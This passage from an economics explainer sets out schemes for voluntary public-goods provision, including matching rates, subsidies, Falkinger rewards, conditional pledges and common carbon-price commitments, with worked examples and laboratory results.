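| 1 | 1 | Both | 7 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | Only A | 7 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| 2 | 1 | Only B | 8 | 16 | 32 |

Suppose both matching rates are 0.5 and B raises its own to 0.6. A now gives up less than B for each unit of the good, so A wants more of it. B sees that A will supply more than B would fund, so B gives nothing directly. A contributes about 3.9 units, and B adds about 2.3 in matching. B's payoff rises by almost 5, and A's falls by almost as much.

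A has the same reason to outbid B, and the bidding continues until both rates reach 1. Above 1, the matching party pays more than half of the total, so a higher offer loses money, as the last row shows. A rate of 1 is the only common rate at which neither party gains by changing its own.

This equilibrium is not very firm, however. If B stays at 1, A does equally well at any rate between 0 and 1. A's rate stays up because B would respond to a lower one by lowering its own. If B expected A to announce 0.5, for example, B would rather announce 0.6 than 1.

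*A Non-Cournot Model of Voluntary Collective Action* (Guttman, 1982) also includes a version in which one party makes an offer and the other accepts it. The party making the offer gets more of the gains, so the other would rather make an offer too. Guttman therefore has everyone announce matching rates at the same time.

Guttman's 1982 results are less favorable for large groups. He calculates that when parties want more of the good as they become richer, equilibrium matching rates fall below 1, and fall further as the group grows. In one case, with 100 parties each spending 1% of their income on the good, the rate is about a third.

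Leif Danziger and Adi Schnytzer reached a more favourable result in a 1991 article. In their version, each party offers to pay a share of the cost of the other's contribution. This is equivalent to matching, because a party that matches at a rate of 1 pays half the cost. According to *Participation Constraints of Matching Mechanisms* (Liu, 2014), they extended Guttman's efficient outcome to any number of parties and to more general preferences.

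Much of the difference probably comes from a simplification in Guttman's calculation, which assumes that parties respond to each other's direct contributions as they would without matching. But when two parties both match at a rate of 1, each unit B gives directly requires A to give one matching unit and adds two units to the total. A unit given directly by A has the same effect on A's own giving and on the total. A can therefore cut its direct contribution by one unit for each unit B gives and end up where it started, however much its demand for the good depends on its wealth.

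### Subsidies and rewards

Varian's *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities when Agents are Well-Informed* (1994) describes a more general scheme, the compensation mechanism. It also has two stages, but the parties announce amounts of money. B names the subsidy that A will receive for each unit A contributes, and A names the charge that B will pay for each of those units. A also pays a small penalty if its figure differs from B's. The roles are reversed for B's contribution.

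A names the figure it expects B to name, to avoid the penalty. B's figure affects how much A gives, so B picks the figure that gets A to give the amount that suits B best. If both figures are 2, a unit costs A a net 4, and A stops when the total is 6. Another unit would then be worth 4 to B, which is charged only 2 for it, so B would raise the subsidy, and A would raise the charge to match. If both figures are 4, the total is 8. Another unit would then be worth only 2 to B, which is charged 4 for it, so B would lower the subsidy. Neither wants to change its figure when both are 3, and the total is then 7.

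A simpler version works when the choice is all-or-nothing. Bob and Sally each gain 25 if they split the cost of the radio station, but Bob gains 100 if Sally pays for it alone. Suppose each makes a binding promise to pay the other 75 for contributing. If Sally contributes, Bob gets 25 whether or not he contributes. If she doesn't, he gets 25 by contributing and nothing otherwise. Contributing is therefore a weakly dominant strategy for both, and the two payments cancel out when both contribute.

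Such payments do not always remove the need for trust. *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Charness, Frechette and Qin, 2005) studies them in dilemmas where the two players have different payoffs. In these games, every pair of payments that supports cooperation in theory leaves the players with a coordination game. Each player then wants to cooperate if the other will, but will defect if they expect the other to.

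In 1996, Josef Falkinger proposed a scheme that doesn't require the parties to announce anything. Each party receives a reward for every unit it gives above the others' average, and pays the same amount for every unit it gives below that average. In the two-party example, the right reward is 3, which lowers the giver's net cost to 3 per unit, so both parties stop giving when the total reaches 7. If A gives 4.5 units and B gives 2.5, B pays A 6, and each party's net cost is 21.

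The payments always balance, because one party's reward is another's charge. The best reward is a fixed share of the cost of a unit, (n − 1)/n for n parties, so whoever runs the scheme needs to know how many parties there are but not how much they value the good. In the standard four-person laboratory game, the reward is 0.75 per token. This exceeds the net 0.6 that giving a token normally costs, so giving everything is a dominant strategy.

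| Scheme | What A announces | What A pays | What A receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guttman | A matching rate | Its direct contribution, plus its rate times B's direct contribution | The units B adds to A's direct contribution |
| Varian | A subsidy for B's contribution and a charge to B for A's own | Its contribution, a charge for each unit B gives, and a penalty if A's figure for the charge differs from B's subsidy | A subsidy for each unit A gives |
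| Falkinger | Nothing | Its contribution, plus a charge for each unit by which it falls short of B | A reward for each unit by which it exceeds B |

A party can decline to offer a matching rate, but no party can opt out of Falkinger's charges once they are in force. Bracht, Figuières and Ratto (2004), in *Relative performance of two simple incentive mechanisms in a public good experiment*, therefore call Falkinger's scheme a coercive solution and voluntary subsidies a liberal one. Both schemes need someone to enforce the payments.

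### What if the offers are not binding?

Suppose both parties have announced a matching rate of 1 and each has given 1.75 units directly. Each owes another 1.75 to match the other's gift. If A gives this and B does not, the total is 5.25 instead of 7. B's payoff rises from 24.5 to 28.2, and A's falls to 17.7. A selfish B will therefore break its promise if it can, and A will expect this and ignore the promise.

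Guttman replies that the parties will meet again, and if one breaks a promise, the other will not believe its next one. In the example, B gains 3.7 by cheating once. If both then return to the equilibrium without matching, B loses 4.5 in every later round, so B does better by keeping the promise if, after every round, the chance of another is at least 45%. This requires that the other party can see what B contributed and that there is no known last round.

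In the model, parties make their direct and matching contributions at the same moment, but Liu points out that both take time in practice. Whoever contributes first has to trust the other. Robin Boadway, Zhen Song and Jean-François Tremblay applied matching to international public goods in a 2007 article, and Liu cites their warning that credible commitment can't be taken for granted without a central government. They also studied matching when parties have limited ability to commit.

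The two-party example shows why the form of the limit matters. Suppose neither A nor B can credibly promise a matching rate above 0.5, perhaps because their legislatures would refuse to pay more. Both announce 0.5, the total rises from 4 to 6, and each gets 24 points if they share the cost equally. Each gains 4 of the 4.5 points that full matching would bring, because the first extra units are worth the most.

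The result is much worse if only B can commit. B then offers a rate of one-eighth, and A makes all the direct contributions. The total is 4.7, B's payoff is 32.7 and A's is 10.9. Being able to make binding promises is an advantage in this game, and a party that can't make them may end up providing most of the good. Two states that can each make modest promises could therefore do better together than a pair in which only one can make promises.

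### Who loses from matching?

An offer to match can leave the recipient worse off. *Pareto Improvements under Matching Mechanisms in a Public Good Economy* (Liu, 2014) showed that when both parties are contributing, a party gains by offering to match and loses by accepting an offer. In our example, which is an extreme case, if B offers a rate of 0.1 and A offers nothing, A's payoff falls from 20 to 10.3, because B stops contributing directly and leaves A to supply nearly all of the good.

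Even matching rates that produce the efficient total can leave someone worse off. In an example from Liu, two parties have incomes of 9 and 12 (scaled up from the original), and each party's payoff is its private consumption multiplied by the total amount of the good.

| | Poorer party's consumption | Richer party's consumption | Public good | Poorer party's payoff | Richer party's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
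| No matching | 7 | 7 | 7 | 49 | 49 |
| Efficient matching | 4.5 | 6 | 10.5 | 47.25 | 63 |

Matching leaves the poorer party worse off, even though the richer party matches at a rate of 4/3 and the poorer party at 3/4. Without matching, the poorer party contributes 2 and the richer party contributes 5. With matching, the poorer party contributes 4.5, and the extra public good does not make up for the consumption it gives up. A poorer party that foresaw this would refuse to take part.

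Differences in how much the parties value the good cause similar problems. Suppose B's benefit is half of A's. Without matching, A supplies 4 units and B supplies none, so A gets 8 and B gets 16. The efficient total is now 6, and to reach it B must match at a rate of 0.5 and A at a rate of 2. A then gets 18 and B gets 9, so B is worse off than without matching, even though their combined payoff rises by 3. If the parties wrongly believed that they valued the good equally and both announced a matching rate of 1, the total would be 7, above the efficient level, and B would get 1.75.

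So the parties need to know each other's preferences to set the right rates, and B has a strong incentive to hide its own. Guttman acknowledges that matching requires a lot of information, which is harder to collect in larger groups. Liu notes that the problem is worse for countries, because nobody can easily measure how much a whole country values something.

Liu's remedy is to start with low matching rates. If both parties already contribute something, some pair of low rates will always benefit both, whatever their preferences. Low rates also require less information, because the parties need to know only how each would respond to a slight change. Less ambitious promises are also easier to believe. In the original two-party example, rates of 0.1 on both sides would raise each payoff from 20 to 21.5 if the parties shared the cost equally. But they would have to negotiate these rates, because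 each could gain by offering slightly more than the other.

A party that contributes nothing can sometimes make both parties better off by offering to match the other's contributions. If A supplies all 4 units in the original example, A gets 8 and B gets 32. If B then offers to match one-eighth of A's contribution, A's payoff rises to 10.9 and B's to 32.7. A gains because B had no direct contribution to withdraw.

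### When some parties stop contributing

Matching works as intended only if every party contributes directly, because only direct contributors weigh the value of another unit of the good against its reduced price. Buchholz, Cornes and Rübbelke (2011), in *Matching as a Cure for Underprovision of Voluntary Public Good Supply*, argue that the parties are unlikely to all contribute directly unless somebody tailors the matching rates to their incomes.

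In the main example, two parties have identical tastes and a combined income of 12. Without matching, both contribute as long as each has an income between 4 and 8, and their contributions total 4, while the efficient total is 6. If each matches the other's direct contributions at a rate of 1, they reach the efficient total with both contributing directly only when each has an income of exactly 6.

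Suppose their incomes are 7 and 5 instead. The richer party gives 3.5 directly. The poorer one gives nothing directly but owes 3.5 in matching, which leaves it 1.5 for everything else. The total is 7, more than the efficient amount. If we measure payoffs as in Liu's example, the poorer party's payoff falls from 16 to 10.5, while the richer party's rises from 16 to 24.5.

Buchholz and colleagues prove that, when matching rates are designed for efficiency, too little of the good is not normally supplied if some parties stop contributing directly. If anything, there will be too much. They find this somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't help the party that has to pay for the excess.

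Their result also assumes that nobody runs out of money. In a counterexample, two parties have incomes of 10 and a third has an income of 4. The third promises two units for every unit the others give directly. The other two give 2 each, so the third owes 8 but can pay only 4. The total is 8, short of the efficient 12. A generous matching offer can therefore fail if the party making it can't afford it, even if that party intends to keep its word.

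### Laboratory tests

Guttman (1986) ran an early test at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported in *Matching behavior and collective action. Some experimental evidence*. Participants' contributions rose and fell together, contrary to the standard theory that when one party gives more, others give less. Combined contributions first declined and then recovered. This fits the idea that people give to encourage others, but it is not strong evidence for the matching model in particular, because the contributions of conditional cooperators with no such strategy would also move together.

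James Andreoni and Hal Varian tested binding payments more directly in 1999. Their participants played a prisoner's dilemma, with and without a first stage in which each could promise to pay the other for cooperating. According to Bracht and colleagues, one-third of participants cooperated without the payments and two-thirds did with them. Theory implied that everybody would cooperate when the payments were available, but a third still defected.

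Falkinger's scheme has done even better. Falkinger and colleagues tested it with different group sizes and payoffs in *A Simple Mechanism for the Efficient Provision of Public Goods* (2000). In one version, each member of a group of four received 50 points, and in theory the scheme would raise each member's contribution from 10 points to 30. According to Bracht and colleagues, contributions across the experiments jumped towards the efficient level as soon as the scheme began, and the Nash equilibrium predicted behaviour unusually well.

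Bracht and colleagues then compared rewards with mutual subsidies in the same game. They put 84 University of Bristol students in fixed pairs and gave each student 50 points a round to divide between a private activity and a public good. The pairs played 20 rounds without any scheme and then 20 with one. Under the subsidy scheme, each player first offered to pay a share of the cost of their partner's contribution, and then both contributed. The efficient total contribution for a pair was 40 points.

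| Total contributed by a pair | Reward of 1/3 | Reward of 9/19 | Mutual subsidies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 24 | 30 | 30 |
| No scheme, in theory | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| No scheme, last five rounds | 25.1 | 23.0 | 24.4 |
| With scheme, in theory | 30 | 38 | 40 |
| With scheme, first five rounds | 38.4 | 52.2 | 37.1 |
| With scheme, last five rounds | 29.0 | 39.0 | 31.7 |

By the end, total contributions under both versions of the reward scheme were within about one point of what the theory predicts. The larger reward was just below one-half, the ideal rate for two players, because at exactly one-half the theory doesn't predict a single contribution for each player. In every block of five rounds, students contributed significantly more with this reward than they had without a scheme. At first they gave far more than the efficient 40.

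Mutual subsidies had a smaller effect. Bracht and colleagues found significantly higher contributions with the scheme than without it only when they compared the last five rounds of each half. Every pair played the 20 ordinary rounds before the scheme began, so some of the initial jump may be a restart effect like the one Andreoni found. The gap in the last five rounds is more convincing, because a restart effect should have faded by then.

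The main problem was that students offered too little in the first stage. In theory, each student should have offered to pay half of the partner's cost, but the average offer was 18.5% in the first ten rounds with subsidies and 17.3% in the last ten. If both members of a pair had offered 17.3% and then contributed selfishly, they would have given about 24 points in total. The actual total was nearly 32, which suggests that some students took even a small offer as a sign of goodwill, although a few pairs with much larger subsidies may also have raised it.

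The students had little reason to work out the best offer. Each would earn 140 points a round with no scheme and selfish play, and only 145 under the efficient outcome. An experiment with more at stake might produce larger offers, so these results don't rule out mutual subsidies as a practical scheme.

Bracht and colleagues suggest two other explanations. First, an offer of payment may weaken people's own willingness to cooperate, and a small subsidy may not be enough to make up for that. Second, the schemes differ in how easy they are to learn. Under Falkinger's rewards, players who simply adjust to the last round tend to move towards the equilibrium. But to choose a good subsidy, a player has to predict how a partner will respond to it, and that response also depends on the partner's own offer.

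## What if a pledge binds only when enough others join?

Making a conditional pledge takes less foresight than setting a matching rate, because a party only has to decide what it will give and how many others must join. For example, a state could promise to cap its AI development once certain rivals had capped theirs.

In the standard four-person game, a person who gives all 20 tokens alone ends up with 8. Suppose the person instead pledges 20 tokens on condition that all three others give 20 too. If they do, everyone gets 32. If anyone refuses, the pledge lapses and the person still has at least 20, so the condition removes the risk of contributing alone.

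The condition also removes the temptation to free ride. A free rider among three unconditional contributors earns 44. When all the pledges depend on each other, one refusal cancels them all, and the person who refuses gets 20 instead of 32. If the only choices are to sign or refuse, signing is weakly dominant, because a signature changes the outcome only when the other three have signed. But everybody refusing is still an equilibrium, because one person's signature would then change nothing.

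A lower threshold makes agreement easier but brings back free riding. If the pledge took effect with three signatures, the signers would get 24 each and the fourth person 44, so each would prefer to be the one who stayed out. But if all four must sign, one person who doesn't care about the good can block it for everyone.

### Letting each party name its own condition

*The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) describes a scheme in which each party decides how many others must contribute for its own pledge to bind. "Binary" means that a party gives either a fixed amount or nothing. *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) reports a test of the scheme in groups of five. Each person had 10 points to keep or contribute, and each contribution paid 6 points to every member. Participants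 chose a number from 0 to 5, where 0 meant always contributing, 3 meant contributing only if at least three others did, and 5 meant never contributing.

More than one outcome may satisfy everyone's conditions. If all five people choose 4, meaning each will contribute only if at least four others do, their conditions are met if everybody contributes and also if nobody does. The mechanism picks the outcome with the most contributors, so everybody contributes. If three people choose 2, one chooses 4 and one chooses 5, only the three who chose 2 contribute. If those three had chosen 3 instead, nobody would contribute.

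| Contributors | Each contributor gets | Each non-contributor gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | 50 |
| 1 | 6 | 16 | 70 |
| 2 | 12 | 22 | 90 |
| 3 | 18 | 28 | 110 |
| 4 | 24 | 34 | 130 |
| 5 | 30 | – | 150 |

Every row except the second can be a Nash equilibrium, so, as Reischmann concedes, the prediction is nearly useless. The case for the scheme therefore depends on how people revise their conditions when they play repeatedly. Reischmann assumes that people switch only to conditions that leave them at least as well off if the others repeat their last choices. Reischmann also assumes that they avoid any condition that could oblige them to contribute in an outcome worse for them than the present one.

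Suppose three people contribute, each requiring two others, and the remaining two have chosen 5. Those two get 28 points each. Either can safely switch to 4, because that person would then contribute only if all five did, and would get 30 points. Once both have switched, everyone contributes.

The process can also stop at four contributors who each require three others. The fifth person gets 34 points and would get less by joining. A contributor who withdrew would cancel the other three contributions and drop from 24 points to 10. Reischmann and Oechssler prove that all stable outcomes are Pareto efficient, meaning nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. This is a weaker standard than maximizing the sum of payoffs, since the outcome with four contributors meets it but earns the group 130 points instead of 150.

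In the experiment, 195 people in Heidelberg played 20 rounds in fixed groups. Some groups could attach conditions to their contributions, while others simply chose whether to contribute. When everyone valued the good and knew that the others did, 93% contributed in the last ten rounds with conditions and 60% without. In the last four rounds, all eight groups with conditions had four or five contributors.

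Reischmann also ran versions in which each person had a 20% chance of getting nothing from the good, and nobody knew who they were. Among those who benefited, contribution rates in the last ten rounds were 81% with conditions and 53% without. But at the end, contributions in the groups with conditions collapsed, falling further than in the ordinary game. Some people tried to free ride on a working arrangement, and their withdrawal cancelled the others' contributions too.

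Reischmann's two assumptions predict groups' final outcomes better than the choices that lead to them. Of the 20 groups with conditions, 14 had settled on one outcome by the end, and all 14 outcomes were Pareto efficient. But only 41% of choices in the simpler version and 53% in the other satisfied both assumptions. People rarely made choices that immediately lost them points, but they often took risks that the theory rules out.

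*Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (Oechssler, 2026) extends the idea to contributions of different sizes and kinds. Each party makes two conditional offers at a time, one to protect the current arrangement and one to propose something better. In the two-party example, A and B each give 2 units without a scheme. If they have progressed to 2.5 each, A can again offer 2.5 in return for 2.5, and also offer 3.5 in return for 3.5. If B isn't ready for the larger deal, they keep the smaller one. If A made only the new offer, they would fall back to 2 each.

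Oechssler reports that a version of the scheme worked in groups of up to 15 people, and that a similar one raised more than €60,000 for Ukraine. Donors to the fundraiser could, for example, promise €50 on condition that at least 50 people promised at least €50.

### Pledges that vary by degree

Jobst Heitzig's *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (2025) describes a mechanism that allows more detailed pledges. Each party submits a schedule, or conditional commitment function, stating the most it will give for every combination of contributions by the others. This amount can't fall as the others give more. The parties then owe the largest contributions consistent with all the schedules.

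Suppose ten parties each value every unit of the good at 1, and giving q units costs a party q²/2. Without a scheme, each party gives 1 unit whatever the others do, and each gets a net benefit of 9.5. If each gave 10 units, each would get 50. If all ten submit the schedule "10 units if each of the others gives at least 10, otherwise 1", everyone gives 10. If one party offers less, the other nine give 1 unit each, and that party gets at most 9.5.

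The same reasoning also supports worse outcomes. If the schedules specify 5 units instead of 10, each party gets 37.5, and none can do better by acting alone. In general, any outcome that leaves every party at least as well off as it would be without the scheme can be a Nash equilibrium.

Heitzig therefore looks for outcomes that no group of parties could improve on by changing their schedules together. An outcome with ten parties stuck at 5 units fails this test, because they would all gain by moving to 10 together. The outcomes that pass form the core. No subgroup can do better than a core outcome by cooperating on its own while the others give only what they would without a scheme.

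The core does not always include the outcome with the highest total payoff. In an example with three countries cutting emissions, the highest total requires the largest cuts from the country where cuts are cheapest, but climate change also harms that country least. That country would get a payoff of 0, compared with 5.5 without the scheme, so it would refuse.

Heitzig also proves that the parties can reach the core without negotiating. They start with no offers, and each in turn picks its favourite outcome among those the others' schedules allow, then offers every deal it considers just as good. After one round, the outcome is in the core. Parties who move early may regret being so generous, so Heitzig also simulated 30 years of more cautious offers 100 times, and nearly all the runs came close to the core. The article has no experiment with people, who may find whole schedules much harder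 to write than a single number.

Countries could put such schedules into national law. Some US states have done something similar by joining the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, which changes how they choose the president only if enough other states join.

Conditional pledges can also link different kinds of concession. Heitzig reconstructs the 1978 G7 deal in Bonn as a circle of promises. The United States would cut oil imports if France cut tariffs, France would cut tariffs if Germany raised its growth, Germany would do so if Britain cut tariffs, and so on through Japan and Canada back to the United States. If any country had broken the circle, all but two of the concessions would have lapsed.

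### Redistributing shortfalls when nobody can bind themselves

The schemes above assume that a party can't back out once the others have met its conditions. Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, drop this assumption. Their strategy, Linear Compensation, is for parties that contribute repeatedly and have already agreed on individual targets. After each period, each party's new obligation is

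target + α × (own shortfall − average shortfall).

They illustrate it with three gardeners, Alice, Berta and Celia, who share a carrot harvest equally. Suppose each has a target of 10 baskets, α is 1.5, and only Berta falls short, growing 7. Her shortfall is 3 and the average shortfall across the three is 1, so next year she owes 13 baskets and the other two owe 8.5 each, which keeps the total at 30. If everyone meets these obligations, each gardener's target returns to 10 the year after.

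Suppose also that, near the target, a basket costs 3 to grow and is worth 1 to each gardener. Berta saves 9 by falling short and loses 3 from the smaller harvest, so she gains 6. Her three extra baskets the next year cost her 9. She gains from cheating overall only if she values next year's payoffs at less than two-thirds of this year's.

Keeping the total constant makes the threat believable. Under tit for tat, punishing a defection hurts both sides, so both would rather skip the punishment. Here Alice and Celia each save 4.5 when Berta makes up her shortfall, so they have no reason to excuse her. Heitzig and colleagues contrast this with the Kyoto Protocol, which added 1.3 times a country's shortfall to its next target and left everyone else's target unchanged. Under the Kyoto rule, the total would then exceed the efficient amount, which would tempt the parties to renegotiate, and a country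 that never caught up would escape any penalty.

Heitzig and colleagues prove that neither a single party nor a group can gain by departing from this strategy for any length of time. The proof requires that everyone can see past contributions, that there is no known last period, and that an extra unit costs every party the same, as it would with a well-functioning market in emission permits. It also assumes that contributions can rise or fall without limit. If Berta fell short every year, the others would have to keep cutting their contributions, eventually below zero. A country can make a negative contribution by emitting more than it had planned, but only up to a point.

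### Will people join if others can stay out?

Even if pledges are binding, people have to agree to make them, and each would rather leave that to the others. *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) studied this choice in fixed groups of four over 20 rounds. In each round, people first said whether they were willing to join an organization whose members had to contribute all 20 of their points. Those who were willing then learned how many others were, and the organization formed only if they all agreed to go ahead. Its members shared a cost of 2 points, and outsiders could contribute whatever they liked.

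With a marginal return of 0.4, two members would get 15 points each, less than the 20 they would have if nobody contributed. Three members would get about 23 each, while an outsider who gave nothing would get 44. If all four joined, each would get 31.5. In theory there are several equilibria, including one with no organization, but the most natural prediction for selfish players is that exactly three will join, because the organization would survive losing one of four members but not one of three.

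| | Return of 0.4 | Return of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest organization that benefits its members | 3 | 2 |
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 43% | 61% |
| Successful organizations that included all four people | 83% | 68% |
| Success rate when three people were willing | 23% | 37% |
| Success rate when all four were willing | 69% | 91% |
| Average contribution when people could form an organization | 10.6 | 14.1 |
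| Average contribution when they could not | 5.0 | 12.4 |

People mostly rejected organizations that left somebody out, even when joining would have earned them more than if nobody contributed. In effect, many made their pledge conditional on everyone else joining. The option to form an organization doubled contributions when the return was 0.4, but made no statistically significant difference at 0.65.

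Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the rejections to a dislike of unfairness, because members would earn much less than the outsider. The rejections may also have been selfish, since the same four people met for 20 rounds and three might have turned down a partial organization to pressure the fourth to join next time.

Other experiments suggest that forming the group is the hard part. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* that few people joined coalitions whose rules made members do whatever was best for the coalition as a whole. Dannenberg and Gallier surveyed the research in *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems* and found that people tend to cooperate more under rules they have chosen than under rules imposed on them. But a significant share of players fail to adopt any rules, and those players often do poorly.

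### Goods that exist only above a threshold

So far, each contribution has done some good by itself. But some goods exist only once contributions reach a threshold, like a bridge that is useless until it spans the river. Avoiding a catastrophe can work the same way if the danger begins at a known point. Each party's contribution may then be essential, which gives even a selfish party a reason to contribute.

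In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment (*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, 2012), fear of a known threshold made people almost certain to act together to avoid it, even when they did not know how much damage crossing it would do. When they did not know where the threshold was, the free-rider problem returned.

Their follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied the amount of uncertainty. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) describe its design in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Groups of ten played a single round, and each player started with €31. A player could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15.

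When the threshold was 150 chips, a group could reach it if everyone bought ten cheap chips and five expensive ones. Each player would then finish with €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody bought any. A player who bought one chip fewer would save at most €1 and lose €15.05, so nobody would gain by cheating. Everyone buying nothing is also an equilibrium, because one player can't supply 150 chips alone. But everyone prefers the first equilibrium, so the players only need to coordinate, and even non-binding promises can help.

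If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, one more chip would reduce the chance of catastrophe by only about one percentage point. An expensive chip, which costs €1, would then be worth about €0.20 to its buyer, including the €0.05 that every chip pays. It would be worth €2 to the whole group, so everyone would want the others to buy it. Its value to the buyer in euros is about 15 divided by the width of the range, plus 0.05, which exceeds the price only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips.

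| Threshold | Value of one more expensive chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

The results change between ranges of 10 and 20 chips, as the calculation predicts. However, each version had only ten groups, and fewer than half succeeded with the narrowest range, even though buying enough chips was in each player's own interest if the others did too.

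Real governments may learn more about a danger as they approach it. Hurlstone and colleagues tested the effect of such learning with 240 people in Western Australia, who played in groups of six for ten rounds. Each had $40 and could contribute up to $4 a round. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, its members lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups unexpectedly received better information about the threshold halfway through.

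| What the group knew about the threshold | Average total contribution | Groups that contributed at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 40% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 70% |

The more precise warning significantly raised contributions in the second half of the game. It also seems to have helped groups reach $120, the average threshold. 70% of groups did so, compared with 30% under the less precise warning, but with ten groups in each version the difference could be chance. Only two of the ten groups given the more precise warning contributed the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety, although this would have cost each player just $22. Uncertainty did not make people entirely selfish, since groups facing the widest range contributed more than the total of about $11 that Hurlstone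 and colleagues calculate for self-interested groups.

In both experiments players could announce how much they intended to give, but these announcements weren't binding. Binding conditional pledges could have overcome even the widest uncertainty in Barrett and Dannenberg's game. If all ten players had pledged to buy all 20 of their chips provided everyone else did, they would certainly have avoided the catastrophe and finished with €30 each. A player who refused would have cancelled the deal and risked ending up with about €16.

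## Why might one common commitment beat separate national ones?

With conditional pledges, each party still sets its own terms, whereas a common commitment holds everyone to the same level. Economists have developed this idea mainly for climate change, where the level would be a carbon price, a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide a country emits. *Global Carbon Pricing* (Cramton, MacKay and colleagues, 2017) collects chapters by supporters of the idea, who disagree about much of the detail.

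The book's four editors summed up the principle as "I will if you will" in a 2015 article in *Nature*. They imagine a public goods game in which ten selfish players have $10 each, and each dollar contributed returns $0.20 to every player. If a referee holds each player to their own pledge, everyone pledges nothing and keeps $10.

The editors then change one rule, so that every player contributes only as much as the lowest pledge. If the lowest pledge is x, everyone ends up with 10 + x dollars. A player who pledges $10 no longer risks giving more than the others, so all ten pledge $10 and finish with $20.

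In the original game, a pledge changes only one player's contribution. Under the new rule, raising the lowest pledge by a dollar raises all ten contributions, which costs each player $1 and returns $2. *How to Negotiate Ambitious Global Emissions Abatement* (Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft, 2013) compares this to voting for a tax. Few people would donate to a highway fund, because their own gift would hardly improve the roads. People may still vote for a gasoline tax for highways, because everyone else will pay it too.

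The referee enforces pledges in both games, so enforcement alone doesn't solve the problem. If drivers chose their own speed limits, the police could enforce every limit without slowing anyone down.

### The minimum rule with two parties

In the two-party example, A and B each give 2 units when they choose separately. Suppose instead that each proposes a level and the lower proposal binds both. At a common level of x the total is 2x, so each party's payoff is

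10(2x) − (2x)²/2 − 6x = 14x − 2x².

This is highest when x is 3.5, the efficient level, and each party then gets 24.5.

Proposing 3.5 is weakly dominant. If the other party proposes less, its proposal sets the level, and going lower still would only make things worse. If the other party proposes more, one's own proposal sets the level, and 3.5 is the best choice. The two could still get stuck at a lower level, because if A proposes 2, B gains nothing by proposing more than 2. But neither has any reason to propose less than 3.5. (The next section describes experiments on whether people behave this way.)

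This result depends on the parties being alike. Suppose B cares less about the good, so that the 10G in its payoff becomes 8G. B's payoff at a common level of x is now 10x − 2x², so it proposes 2.5. That level binds both parties and gives A a payoff of 22.5 and B a payoff of 12.5.

B does better by refusing to join. Without an agreement, A gives 4 units and B gives nothing, so A gets 8 and B gets 24. If the common level is only a minimum, B could also join and propose zero, leaving A to supply the 4 units voluntarily. The ten players in the referee's game can't leave or give more than the common level, so neither problem arises there. The rule raises A and B's combined payoff from 32 to 35, but B will need a payment, a penalty for staying out or some other reason to accept it.

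### Letting a majority decide

When many unequal countries make proposals, the lowest could be close to zero. Cramton and colleagues note that poor countries have more urgent needs, some northern countries may not mind a little warming, and oil exporters lose money when demand for oil falls. In Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft's *An International Carbon-Price Commitment Promotes Cooperation*, each country instead names the highest price it would accept. The common price is then the highest that countries producing, say, 70% of emissions would accept, and only those countries sign.

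In a 2014 article, Martin Weitzman modelled an imaginary World Climate Assembly that sets one carbon price for all countries by simple majority, with votes weighted by population. He restates the argument in *Global Carbon Pricing*. A higher price costs a country more, but it also makes every other country cut its emissions. Weitzman calls this benefit a "countervailing force", because it offsets the temptation to vote for a low price.

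Suppose three countries of equal size respond to a carbon price in the same way. Each country's cuts are proportional to the price, and each further cut costs more than the last. A country acting alone sets its price equal to its own benefit from a tonne of cuts. Under a common price, each tonne it cuts is matched by one from each of the other two, so it votes for a price three times as high.

| | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 |
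|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit from each tonne cut anywhere | $10 | $20 | $60 |
| Price it sets for itself | $10 | $20 | $60 |
| Common price it votes for | $30 | $60 | $180 |

The efficient price is $90, the sum of the three benefits. A majority would settle on $60, while the minimum rule would produce only $30. If Country 2's benefit were $30 and Country 3's were $50, the majority would choose $90. Weitzman's general result is that the voted price is as close to the efficient price as the median benefit per person is to the mean.

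A majority can also set the price too high. Christian Gollier and Jean Tirole give an example in their chapter in which only ten of 100 countries emit anything. Each tonne does $100 of damage worldwide. Eliminating the first 80% of emissions costs $50 a tonne, and the rest costs $200. The efficient policy would eliminate only the first 80%, but the 90 countries without emissions vote for a price of $200 because they bear none of the cost. The ten emitters would probably leave the agreement.

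Countries that lose the vote may leave even when the price is too low to be efficient. In the three-country example, Country 1's costs at a price of $60 would equal its entire benefit, so it would do better by leaving. Weitzman admits that supposing countries would give an assembly this power is a "heroic assumption".

### Why a price instead of a cap?

The negotiators of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol also began by looking for a common commitment. Many wanted every country to cut its emissions by the same percentage from 1990 levels. Others proposed formulas based on factors such as population growth, income and dependence on fossil fuels. According to Cramton and colleagues, no formula won enough support, and the chairman finally invited the industrialized countries to submit their own numbers. The European Union had offered a 15% cut under a common rule, but settled for 8% when countries failed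 to agree on one.

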